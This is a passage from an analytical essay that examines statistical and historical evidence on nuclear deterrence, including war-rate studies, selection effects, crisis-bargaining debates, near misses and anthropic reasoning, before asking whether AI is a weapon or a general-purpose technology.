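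Numbers like this usually come from a problem statisticians call separation, and that is the most likely explanation here. If the data contain no war between nuclear pairs, the model has no best value for *b*. A *b* of −5 fits better than −2, and −10 fits better still. The program keeps lowering *b* until the fit barely improves, then reports the last value. A factor of 2.7 million corresponds to a *b* of about −14.8, which depends more on the program's stopping rule than on the effect of nuclear weapons.

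Statistical methods for rare events can make such estimates less extreme. Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. They also found no significant difference in low-level conflict after accounting for how much each nuclear pair had fought before both states had nuclear weapons.

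"Not significantly less likely" is a weaker claim than "equally likely". The table shows how many wars would be expected in 1,115 pair-years if nuclear weapons had no effect, under three guesses about how often these states would have fought without them. It treats each pair-year as independent, which overstates how much evidence the data provide.

| War rate without the bomb | Expected wars | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing one at most |
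|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 pair-years | 0.2 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 pair-years | 1.1 | 33% | 69% |
| 1 in 200 pair-years | 5.6 | 0.4% | 2.5% |

The peaceful record of nuclear powers is unremarkable if they are about as warlike as the average pair of states, but very hard to explain without nuclear weapons if they are bitter rivals who would otherwise have fought once every two centuries. The statistics cannot show which guess is right, so the argument returns to the question that divided Mueller and Jervis. Bell and Miller removed the evidence for an enormous effect but did not show that the effect is small, and they allow that nuclear weapons may still deter wars of conquest.

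### Was Kargil a war?

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil. India fought for about two months to drive them out. Whether two nuclear powers have ever fought a war with each other depends largely on whether this fighting counts as one.

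Correlates of War, the research project whose lists many of these studies use, counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. Published figures for Kargil range from 474 to 533 Indian deaths and from 357 to 700 Pakistani deaths, so the total could be anywhere from 831 to 1,233. Correlates of War now lists Kargil as a war. But an older version of its list, *COW Inter-State War Data, 1816-1997 (v3.0)*, stops two years before the fighting began, so a researcher who relied on it would have found no war between nuclear powers.

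Nuclear pairs have had no wars in 1,115 pair-years unless Kargil counts as one. Counting it gives them a rate of war more than four times the one in 5,000 pair-years assumed above for ordinary pairs. A disagreement over a few hundred deaths can therefore change the raw rate from zero to above average, and better statistical methods won't fix that.

Scholars disagree about how nuclear weapons affected the 1999 Kargil war. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two well-known explanations for why India kept its troops on its own side of the Line of Control. S. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support, while Sumit Ganguly infers that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the main reason. Scholars also disagree about why Pakistan took the risk. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the common view that the 1998 nuclear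 tests made Pakistan bolder.

### Which pairs belong in the comparison?

Rauchhaus's study and Bell and Miller's study both used every pair of states in the world. Bailo and Goldsmith object that this gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan in estimating what happens without nuclear weapons. Hundreds of thousands of irrelevant observations make a world without nuclear weapons look more peaceful than it would be for real rivals, and make the results look more precise than they are.

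Their alternative, synthetic control, builds a stand-in for each nuclear pair from a weighted average of other pairs with a similar history of conflict. The stand-in for India and Pakistan is 57 per cent Egypt–Israel, 32 per cent Greece–Turkey and 11 per cent Nicaragua–Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile–Argentina. It follows the real pair reasonably well until 1990, the year to which Bailo and Goldsmith date Pakistan's bomb. After that, real conflict rises well above the stand-in, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. The paradox did not hold for the other two pairs. Conflict between China and India stayed close to its stand-in after India acquired the bomb, and conflict between North Korea and the United States fell below its stand-in, though with only four years of data.

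Even that case is doubtful. More than half of the stand-in is Egypt and Israel, which had stopped fighting for reasons unrelated to South Asia and signed a peace treaty in 1979. Some of the gap after 1990 may reflect that treaty. The conflict scale also gives its top score for deaths to any war that killed at least 1,000 people, so Kargil gets the same score for deaths as the far bloodier India–Pakistan war of 1971. If nuclear weapons kept Kargil from growing into a war that large, the scale would not show it.

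Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, re-examined Bell and Miller's evidence. Suh objected that they included every pair of states and used a model that pools very different pairs. Using other methods to account for differences between pairs, Suh found that nuclear-armed states are less likely to be the target of a militarized dispute, which can range from a threat of force to war.

Suh contradicts Bell and Miller only on low-level conflict. Bell and Miller had found more of it in pairs of countries with one nuclear state, apparently because a state that gets the bomb widens its interests and starts disputes with new opponents. Suh found that this emboldening effect was not robust. On war between two nuclear powers, Suh's result doesn't restore the 2.7 million estimate or refute Bell and Miller's finding of no significant difference. The bomb could easily discourage other countries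 from starting disputes with its owner and still have no measurable effect on war between two owners, which is much rarer.

| Study | War between nuclear pairs | Lesser conflict between nuclear pairs | When only one state has the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | Far less likely | More risk-taking | More disputes and more war |
| Bell and Miller | No significant difference | No significant difference | More low-level conflict, no more war |
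| Bailo and Goldsmith | Not tested separately | Higher than expected in one pair of three | Not tested |

Suh's result doesn't fit in these columns, because it concerns who gets targeted and not how often a given type of pair fights.

All of these studies count direct clashes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, also measured indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's enemies, and found pairs of nuclear-armed states significantly more likely to engage in it. These pairs may therefore look peaceful in the other data sets partly because some of their violence moved to third countries.

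### The crises that never start

Other researchers study crises instead of years, counting how often one state's threat against another worked. This seems to test deterrence more directly, but the crises are not a fair sample, a problem called a selection effect. A government that finds a threat convincing enough never starts a crisis, so its case is missing from the data.

Suppose 100 governments are each tempted to attack a neighbour. In one world the neighbours make weak threats, and in another they make strong ones.

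| | Weak threats | Strong threats |
|---|---|---|
| Never start a crisis | 60 | 95 |
| Start a crisis, then back down | 24 | 1 |
| Start a crisis, then attack | 16 | 4 |
| Failure rate among crises | 40% | 80% |
| Failure rate among all 100 | 16% | 4% |

Strong threats prevent three-quarters of the attacks that would occur under weak ones. Yet in a study of crises alone, strong threats would appear to fail twice as often as weak ones. This is because the few governments that start a crisis despite a strong threat either badly want to attack or think the defender is bluffing, so another warning is unlikely to stop them.

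The political scientist James Fearon worked out the logic in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) and *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). Before a crisis, a challenger can already see the size of the defender's army and which countries the defender has promised to protect. A challenger that goes ahead has already taken these into account, so they should do little to predict how the crisis ends, and may even seem to have the opposite of their real effect. Fearon used this to explain why, in data collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, deterrence failed more often when the defender had a formal alliance with the country under threat. Alliances scare off most challengers before a crisis begins, and the data contain only the rest, so the pattern doesn't show that alliances invite attack. Erik Gartzke took a related argument further in *War Is in the Error Term*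 (1999), arguing that researchers may learn to anticipate crises, but that it will remain hard to predict which of the states that seem willing to fight will do so.

Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to prevent an attack on another. They counted 31 successes, or 57 per cent. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and military ties to the threatened country, and when the defender had a local military advantage. The defender's nuclear weapons made at best a marginal difference. Because of the selection effect, that last finding is weak evidence about whether nuclear weapons deter, since they may deter mainly by preventing crises from starting.

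In *Deterrence: The Elusive Dependent Variable* (1990), Lebow and Stein challenged Huth and Russett's list of deterrence cases. A case counts as a success for deterrence only if a government seriously intended to attack and held back because of the threat. Lebow and Stein reviewed the cases and rejected most of them, often because they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack. Huth and Russett replied that Lebow and Stein had misapplied the definitions and that threats and troop movements are reasonable evidence that a government was considering force.

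If 20 of the 31 successes involved governments that never meant to attack, deterrence succeeded in only 11 of the remaining 34 cases, or 32 per cent. Lebow and Stein's definition of success is more convincing, but applying it requires evidence of intentions that archives rarely provide. Even with false successes removed, the count would still omit cases where deterrence prevented a crisis from starting. Including false successes makes deterrence look too effective, while omitting prevented crises makes it look too weak. Nobody knows the size of either error, so a success rate among crises does not show how often deterrence works.

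### Does it help to have more?

Karp and Zamiska want a lead in AI. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a larger arsenal, which some scholars claim is an advantage even when both sides can retaliate.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, gave that claim a theory and a test. In a nuclear crisis, each side accepts some risk of war in the hope that the other will give in first. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the damage that a nuclear war would do to one's own side and *r* the risk of that war. Standing firm beats giving in as long as

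*r* < *V* / (*V* + *D*)

If *V* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, a state can rationally run a risk of about 1 per cent. If a larger arsenal could destroy enough enemy missiles to halve *D*, the tolerable risk would rise to about 2 per cent. The state with more weapons should therefore hold out longer and win more often. Kroenig tested this on 52 observations of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win.

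Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, point out that Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises. Kroenig splits each crisis into pairs of states and enters each pair twice, so the Cuban missile crisis appears once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann also argue that the Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin crisis of 1961 over an American-led alliance with far more warheads, which counts against the theory that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. Kroenig's method turns this case into four observations in the theory's favour, because it compares Soviet warheads separately with those of Britain and France, even though the United States had promised to defend both. When Sechser and Fuhrmann count allied weapons together, the effect of superiority disappears.

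Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, checked Kroenig's statistics. The two entries for each pair record the same event, so the analysis has to group them. Kroenig's file had 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting this raised the margin of error by about 43 per cent, and a further correction for the small sample raised it again. Together, the corrections raised the *p*-value, the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if superiority made no difference, from 0.003 to 0.072, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

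Higgins and colleagues then questioned the historical accuracy of the data. The data include France in a crisis in 1961, when it had no usable nuclear weapons, and record a Soviet victory in the 1969 border conflict with China, which most scholars consider a stalemate. They also list India as superior to Pakistan in 1999 and 2001, though estimates of the two arsenals overlap. Higgins and colleagues proposed seven sets of changes and found that a probability of about 5 per cent that these were right was enough for Kroenig's result to lose statistical significance, even at a looser cut-off of 0.10.

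Even if every entry were correct, the data could not show whether nuclear or conventional forces decided the outcomes, because the side with more nuclear weapons also had the stronger conventional forces in all but two of the observations. The data contain no democracy that was stronger in conventional forces but weaker in nuclear ones.

Higgins and colleagues found that having a second-strike capability was associated with winning crises in nearly every version of the model. This finding comes from the same few crises, and they warn against drawing any strong conclusions from these data. If it holds, it would support critics of arms races, because it suggests that the ability to retaliate is what matters and that weapons beyond that add little.

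Before these critiques appeared, Kroenig had criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's rival study, which found nuclear threats no better than other threats at forcing an opponent to act. He argued that their data must be faulty because, in some versions of the analysis, weaker states seemed to coerce more successfully than strong ones. Selection might explain this pattern, since a weak state has good reason to issue threats only when it expects them to work, but Kroenig rejected that explanation. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have neglected selection. When targets can foresee a crisis and avoid it, the pairs of states that still end up in one are well matched, so arsenal size predicts little about the outcome, but it should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise.

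The political scientist Erik Voeten, quoted on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, wrote that there is "no good way to draw causal inferences" from data like Kroenig's. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) describes the statistical results on nuclear superiority as conflicting. The nuclear evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that a lead in AI will let a country prevail over its rivals, even if AI is comparable to nuclear weapons. And even if Kroenig's result holds, it is about winning crises, and a government confident of winning may enter more of them.

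### Recent attacks on nuclear-armed states

Nuclear weapons have never made their owners immune to attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and one widely used list includes sixteen wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010. Such lists don't contradict Suh's finding that nuclear-armed states are targeted less often, because they leave out any attacks that were deterred. Recent cases also can't show how many attacks were deterred, but they show which kinds of attack nuclear weapons failed to prevent.

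In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over four days each side attacked the other's air bases with missiles or drones, until a ceasefire on 10 May. Both countries' nuclear weapons failed to prevent these attacks. However, neither army invaded, though both had in 1965. Fear of nuclear escalation is a good explanation, although India said it wanted to punish militants, which it could do without taking territory.

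*Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, an article from Marine Corps University, argues that nuclear deterrence has made conventional war a calculated choice. The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fit that description, but so does much of the fighting in Kashmir before either country had nuclear weapons. According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's page *India*, the conflict had been growing more intense since 2013. Reported deaths in May 2025 were far below the Correlates of War threshold of 1,000, so by that measure the two countries did not fight a war that year.

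Ukraine has gone further against a much larger arsenal. In August 2024 its troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. In June 2025 it used drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at Russian airfields, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons. Russia had repeatedly hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, but it did not. The condition for restraint helps explain why the hints didn't deter Ukraine. Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion, so its *S*, the value of leaving things as they were, was very low. It also had reason to think *q* was low, because a nuclear strike would have done Russia great harm for little military gain.

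Russia's nuclear weapons seem to have done little to restrain Ukraine, but they probably did more to restrain its supporters. NATO countries sent weapons but no armies, and in March 2022 President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. The United States did not let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024. NATO governments might have stayed out of a war with a purely conventional Russia too, but they talked so much about nuclear escalation that it probably played some part in their decisions. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast episode based on Atwell and Logan's article, discusses Ukraine as an example of this kind of indirect conflict.

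Iran attacked Israel directly in April 2024, with more than 300 drones and missiles, and again that October, with about 180 ballistic missiles. In June 2025 it fired hundreds more after Israel bombed its nuclear and military sites. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but Iran's government has no doubt that it does. The bomb therefore failed to prevent large missile attacks by a country without one. Iran had no means of sending an army across the roughly 1,000 kilometres and two countries that separate it from Israel, so the bomb can't be credited with preventing an invasion either.

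Israel's nuclear arsenal may have made Iran more careful. Iran said it had given neighbouring countries 72 hours' notice of the April attack, which a government would not do if it wanted to cause as much damage as possible. But most of the protection that night came from interception. Israel shot down nearly everything with help from the United States, Britain, France and Jordan. This defence by denial would have worked just as well for a country with no nuclear weapons.

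## How much do eight decades without nuclear war prove?

None of these attacks on nuclear-armed states led to a nuclear war, and nothing else has since 1945. Advocates of deterrence often treat that record as their best evidence. Like the absence of a third world war, it can't show what would have happened without the bomb, and eight decades is a short time from which to judge the world with it.

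### The arithmetic of a quiet run

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year, *r*, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through *n* years without a nuclear war is then

(1 − *r*)^*n*

The count of years starts with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, because two rivals could not have fought each other with nuclear weapons before then. This gives *n* = 77.

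| Annual risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The last row shows the usual statistical cut-off. If the risk had been above 3.8 per cent a year, a run this long would have had less than a 5 per cent chance, so a statistician would reject risks that high. But a risk just below the cut-off would still make nuclear war almost certain within a century. Lowering the upper bound to 1 per cent would take a run of about 298 years without nuclear war, lasting until 2247.

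The record also does little to settle whether the annual risk is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent, a difference that matters greatly over a century. Eight decades without nuclear war are only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two equally plausible should now favour the lower one by two to one, but someone who began ten to one in favour of the higher risk should still favour it by five to one.

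All of this assumes a constant risk, which is almost certainly false. *How to Select Observers* (2020), a paper on reasoning about selection effects, remarks that the yearly chance of survival was surely lower in the early days of nuclear weapons. If the risk was 4 per cent a year for the first 14 years and 0.3 per cent for the next 63, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 77 years was 47 per cent. That is almost the same as with a constant 1 per cent risk, but today's risk is less than a third as high. If the 63 safer years came first, the chance would still be 47 per cent, but today's risk would be 4 per cent.

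The length of time without nuclear war can't show whether the danger is rising or falling. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, gives one reason to fear it is rising. Many leaders of newer nuclear powers head personal regimes in which institutions and public opinion do little to check them, so their overconfidence has more influence on what their countries do.

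The years aren't independent either, because hostile governments and faulty warning systems last for years. If a coin toss in 1949 had fixed the annual risk for the whole period at either zero or 4 per cent, the average risk would be 2 per cent, but the chance of no nuclear war would be 52 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if the risk were 2 per cent every year. When good and bad years come in long blocks, decades without nuclear war are weaker evidence of a low average risk, and the 3.8 per cent upper bound is too low.

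### Has war in general declined?

Nobody can look for a trend in nuclear wars, so researchers have asked whether other wars became rarer or smaller after 1945. People saw such trends long before then. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, quotes a passage in which the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle marvelled at nearly forty years of peace. The Crimean War had just ended that peace, but Buckle still thought war was clearly disappearing.

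The best-known attempt to tell a trend from luck is by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) explains the method, which uses the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. It counts as large the quarter of those wars that caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940.

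To see whether luck could produce that gap, Clauset kept the years in which the 95 wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, as there was from 1940 to 2003. Only 11 per cent had a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, the period in which both world wars began.

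Long lulls are common in this model because war sizes vary so much. Clauset asks readers to imagine that Americans' heights varied in a similar way, with the average unchanged. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past them in random order would see a long run of tiny people and might conclude that there were no giants left.

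The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted about two system-wide wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, it would take about 150 years without such a war to establish a trend. If the rate had stayed the same after 1945, there would have been a 19 per cent chance of no system-wide war by 2026.

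*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers a much longer period, with 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average, so if they arrive at random, the chance of sixty years without one is about 50%. The old death tolls are often guesses, but the basic pattern held when Cirillo and Taleb randomly varied the figures or left out some conflicts.

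A lull in war can easily mislead. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a review of Braumoeller's 2019 book, the political scientist Reiter (2020) largely accepted the book's finding of no general decline in war, but noted hopefully that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, arguably excepting Russia and Ukraine. That was the longest such stretch since before Napoleon. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war two months after the review, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

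### Evidence that something changed

A pattern may have a cause even if chance could also have produced it. Clauset's data covered only 95 wars, few of them large, and he acknowledges that a real change could go undetected in such a small sample, though probably not a dramatic one. Cirillo and Taleb write that their data are not evidence for or against a change in violence.

Other researchers have found a break in the pattern of war sizes. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) also analysed 95 wars from the Correlates of War dataset, but they modelled the sizes of all the wars instead of concentrating on the biggest. They found that 1950 best divides the list into two patterns, with smaller wars afterwards. The date is uncertain. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam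 War.

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a computer to find breaks in the data without specifying their number or dates in advance. They first tested their methods on artificial data to see which ones detected breaks that weren't there. In the real data they found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and possible ones in the 1830s and 1990s. These results fit a long peace, but they fit equally well with an unusually violent forty years that ended.

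The strongest case for a decline in war uses better data. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object that Correlates of War's list of wars between states leaves out many nineteenth-century wars, including the Opium Wars, because Britain or France did not recognize one side as a state. These omissions make the past look too peaceful. They instead used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, 82 would be expected between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 began, and the chance of so few is less than 1 in 10,000.

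Their evidence is weaker for bigger wars, which matter most here. For wars with more than about 4,200 soldiers killed, the chance of seeing so few after 1950 rises to just over 3 per cent, and for much larger wars the results are ambiguous. Project Mars lists four wars after 1950 that killed more than 100,000 soldiers, compared with three in the whole nineteenth century. With so few cases, a real decline in the largest wars could easily go unnoticed.

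The evidence for a decline becomes much stronger if researchers divide deaths by world population, as Spagat and colleagues also do. This is a sensible way to measure an average person's risk of dying in battle. But as Clauset points out, population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and more births in Canada don't increase the number of people killed in a war in Yemen.

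The 1950 date fits both nuclear deterrence and the Korean War as explanations for the long peace. The Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon a year earlier, and the Korean War began that year. Spagat and colleagues, like Mueller, think that the war made both sides more cautious. The studies also cover all sorts of wars, including many in which neither side had or feared nuclear weapons. Fewer wars of colonial conquest would help lower the totals, whatever kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other.

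A decline in the number of wars also doesn't mean that those that start are safer. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) analyzes yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and finds that civil wars tend to shrink once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of growing.

### Safeguards or luck?

The arithmetic counts every year without nuclear war the same, but some years came much closer to one than others. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, to surface. According to the science magazine Nautilus, two of the three senior officers thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire the torpedo at a nearby aircraft carrier, but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Witnesses' accounts differ on how close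 the captain came to firing.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not picked up any. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

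One reading of these cases is that safeguards worked. Militaries know that sensors fail, so they install several and have people assess warnings before any weapon is launched. Petrov had a second source to consult, and even if he had believed the satellites, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

The other reading is that the world was lucky, in that the outcome depended on something nobody had arranged. Arkhipov was chief of staff of a group of four submarines and happened to be travelling on B-59. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues might have just passed the warning on. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought both sides "lucked out" in 1962. In an article for Armed Forces Journal, Hatfield contrasts this with the view of a later defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, who attributed the outcome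 of the Cold War to resolve and courage rather than luck.

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined American nuclear accidents and false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared the theory that well-run organizations can make dangerous technology very safe with the theory that complicated, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail whatever their managers do. He had expected the American record to support the first theory, but found the second explained it better. Backup systems can cause accidents, because they add parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw. The 1979 alarm, for example, came from software meant to train people to handle an attack.

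*Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas, 2020) argues that political and military leaders have long admitted that luck helped prevent nuclear war, but scholars have failed to account for it. An earlier article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A government that credits its safeguards when it was lucky may take the same risk again.

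A long list of near misses suggests that such incidents happen often, but also that each was less dangerous than it looks. Suppose there have been 20 serious incidents, each equally likely to end in nuclear war. If that chance was 10 per cent each time, the world had only a 12 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war in all 20. If it was 1 per cent, the world had an 82 per cent chance. The annual risk depends on both how often incidents happen and how likely each is to end in war.

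Researchers could learn more by recording how far each incident got before something stopped it. If 30 of 1,000 false warnings reached a senior commander and one reached a head of government, each barrier would have stopped about 97 per cent of what reached it, as good safeguards should. If 30 reached the commander, 25 reached the head of government and 20 led to preparations for a launch, the later barriers would have stopped very little, and it would be hard to credit anything but luck with preventing a launch. Surprise drills could also show whether most officers in Petrov's position would make the same choice. Some of the evidence for both tests exists, but governments keep much of it secret, and historians know far more about American incidents than about Chinese or Pakistani ones.

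### Would anyone be left to notice?

If deterrence had failed completely, few people would be left to study the failure. This observer selection effect resembles the problem with data on crises, except that the missing cases are whole histories of the world. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on risks such as accidents in particle physics, makes the general point that no observers can find that their own species has already died out. Their record would show no extinction whether the risk was high or low.

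*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to argue that survivors tend to underestimate such risks. Let *P* be the true chance that a catastrophe happens over some period, and *Q* the chance that anyone survives it to look back. Among histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this share is 9 per cent. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If nobody can survive, *Q* is zero and every surviving history looks perfectly safe. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, later called this distortion the "anthropic shadow".

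The argument applies less well to nuclear war than to an asteroid that kills everyone. A nuclear war in 1962 or 1983 would probably have left many people alive, particularly in the southern hemisphere, and some of them would have written its history. The evidence for a lower risk would disappear only if nobody survived. If the world after such a war had half as many observers as it would otherwise have had, the evidence would still favour a 0.1 per cent risk over a 1 per cent risk by about one and a half to one, down from two to one.

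A more basic objection draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and all of them miss. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival is much more likely if they did, even though he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit. In the same way, someone who has been alive since 1949 has learned something about the risk of nuclear war, even if a war would have killed them. Defenders of the shadow reply that people should take their own existence as given and ask only what they would then observe. Philosophers still disagree about which way of reasoning is right, but the objection is persuasive for people who have lived through the danger themselves.

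Even if the shadow argument is correct, it gives no reason to think the risk is high. It only removes the reassurance, leaving people with whatever estimate they would have made without the record. *How to Select Observers* similarly concludes that selection does not change the chance that our world will be short-lived. The shadow argument makes little difference to estimates of nuclear risk anyway, because the record favoured the lower risk by only two to one to begin with.

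### How confident anyone can be

In *How Dangerous?* (2020), Gavin writes that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war." The shortage of data is only one of his reasons. Declassified documents show that Cold War crises were often more dangerous than people thought at the time. But expert predictions have also been much too gloomy. After the Cold War, some leading experts were nearly certain that terrorists would set off a nuclear weapon in the United States.

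Gavin's uncertainty doesn't make every estimate equally good. An average risk of 10 per cent a year since 1949 is very hard to believe, since a constant risk that high would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing this record. Averages of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent are both entirely believable. Fear of nuclear war probably helped to prevent one, since leaders on both sides said they felt it and sometimes acted on it. But it isn't reasonable to be nearly certain of that, or to assume that deterrence will hold for another century because it has held for 77 years.

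## Is AI a weapon or a general technology?

The nuclear record concerns one kind of weapon and, whatever it proves, supports the case for military AI only if AI can deter war in the same way. A nuclear weapon is a discrete weapon, meaning a bounded device that people can identify and count and whose main function is to do harm. Several scholars of war and technology put AI in a different category, with electricity and the computer. If they are right, the claim that AI deters war is too general to be informative, as the same claim about electricity would be.

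### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) lists three features of such technologies on which most economists agree: they keep improving over a long period, many sectors use them for many purposes, and their full benefits depend on complementary changes in other technologies and in how people work. Factories, for example, needed better machine tools before they could give each machine its own electric motor.

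To qualify as general, a technology must have many uses, keep improving and combine well with other inventions. Aircraft engines met the last two conditions, but they have few uses apart from moving aircraft. Ding and Dafoe suggest a rough test from everyday language. People speak of the computerisation of the armed forces, but they have no similar word for aircraft engines.

AI has kept improving since Horowitz assessed its military importance in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). His leading examples were programs built for a single task, such as playing Go, and he thought the use of AI in war had not yet reached the stage of the first tanks in 1916. In June 2026, a US official said that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government computer systems within hours (Associated Press,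 *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to analyse drone video. Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it, and the Pentagon now also uses that system for logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Horowitz noticed early that military and civilian uses differ little, because software that labels objects in drone video does much the same job as software that tags holiday photos.

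AI also depends on complementary changes that the armed forces are still making. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's logistics agency is trying to settle on one authoritative source for its data and to standardise processes that differ between offices. Until it succeeds, a model that predicts shortages of spare parts will work from inconsistent records.

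### AI as an enabler

Horowitz calls AI "the ultimate enabler". It can steer machines such as drones without human supervision, interpret information, and help command forces by making forecasts from large datasets. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI is not a weapon and resembles electricity or computer networks more than a missile or a tank. He was objecting to the phrase "AI arms race", but he still thought military competition over AI was dangerous.

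Lonergan agrees that AI is not a military capability in itself. The four main uses in the survey are intelligence, decision support, weapons and cyber operations, and even these are broad. Decision support ranges from modelling scenarios to letting AI agents make some decisions, and the weapons include drones and possibly nuclear forces and their control systems.

The biggest military gains from AI may come from uses other than drones, which attract the most attention. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces most with organisation, planning and logistics, and do not expect it to replace human judgement in the confusion of war.

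AI, like electricity, is an enabler rather than a weapon, but it can still be very dangerous. Before the First World War, battleships were using electricity to help aim their guns.

### Electricity and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe asked whether general-purpose technologies change military power differently from narrower inventions. They compared electricity with the submarine, mainly from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. Both changed how countries fought, and armed forces adopted them in the same period, so the politics of the time or a navy's general attitude to new inventions can't easily explain a difference between them. But submarines had few uses beyond attack and reconnaissance, and underwater technology had very few civilian uses. They drew on engineers' trade journals, military histories and the records of more than 8,000 British men who appealed against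 conscription.

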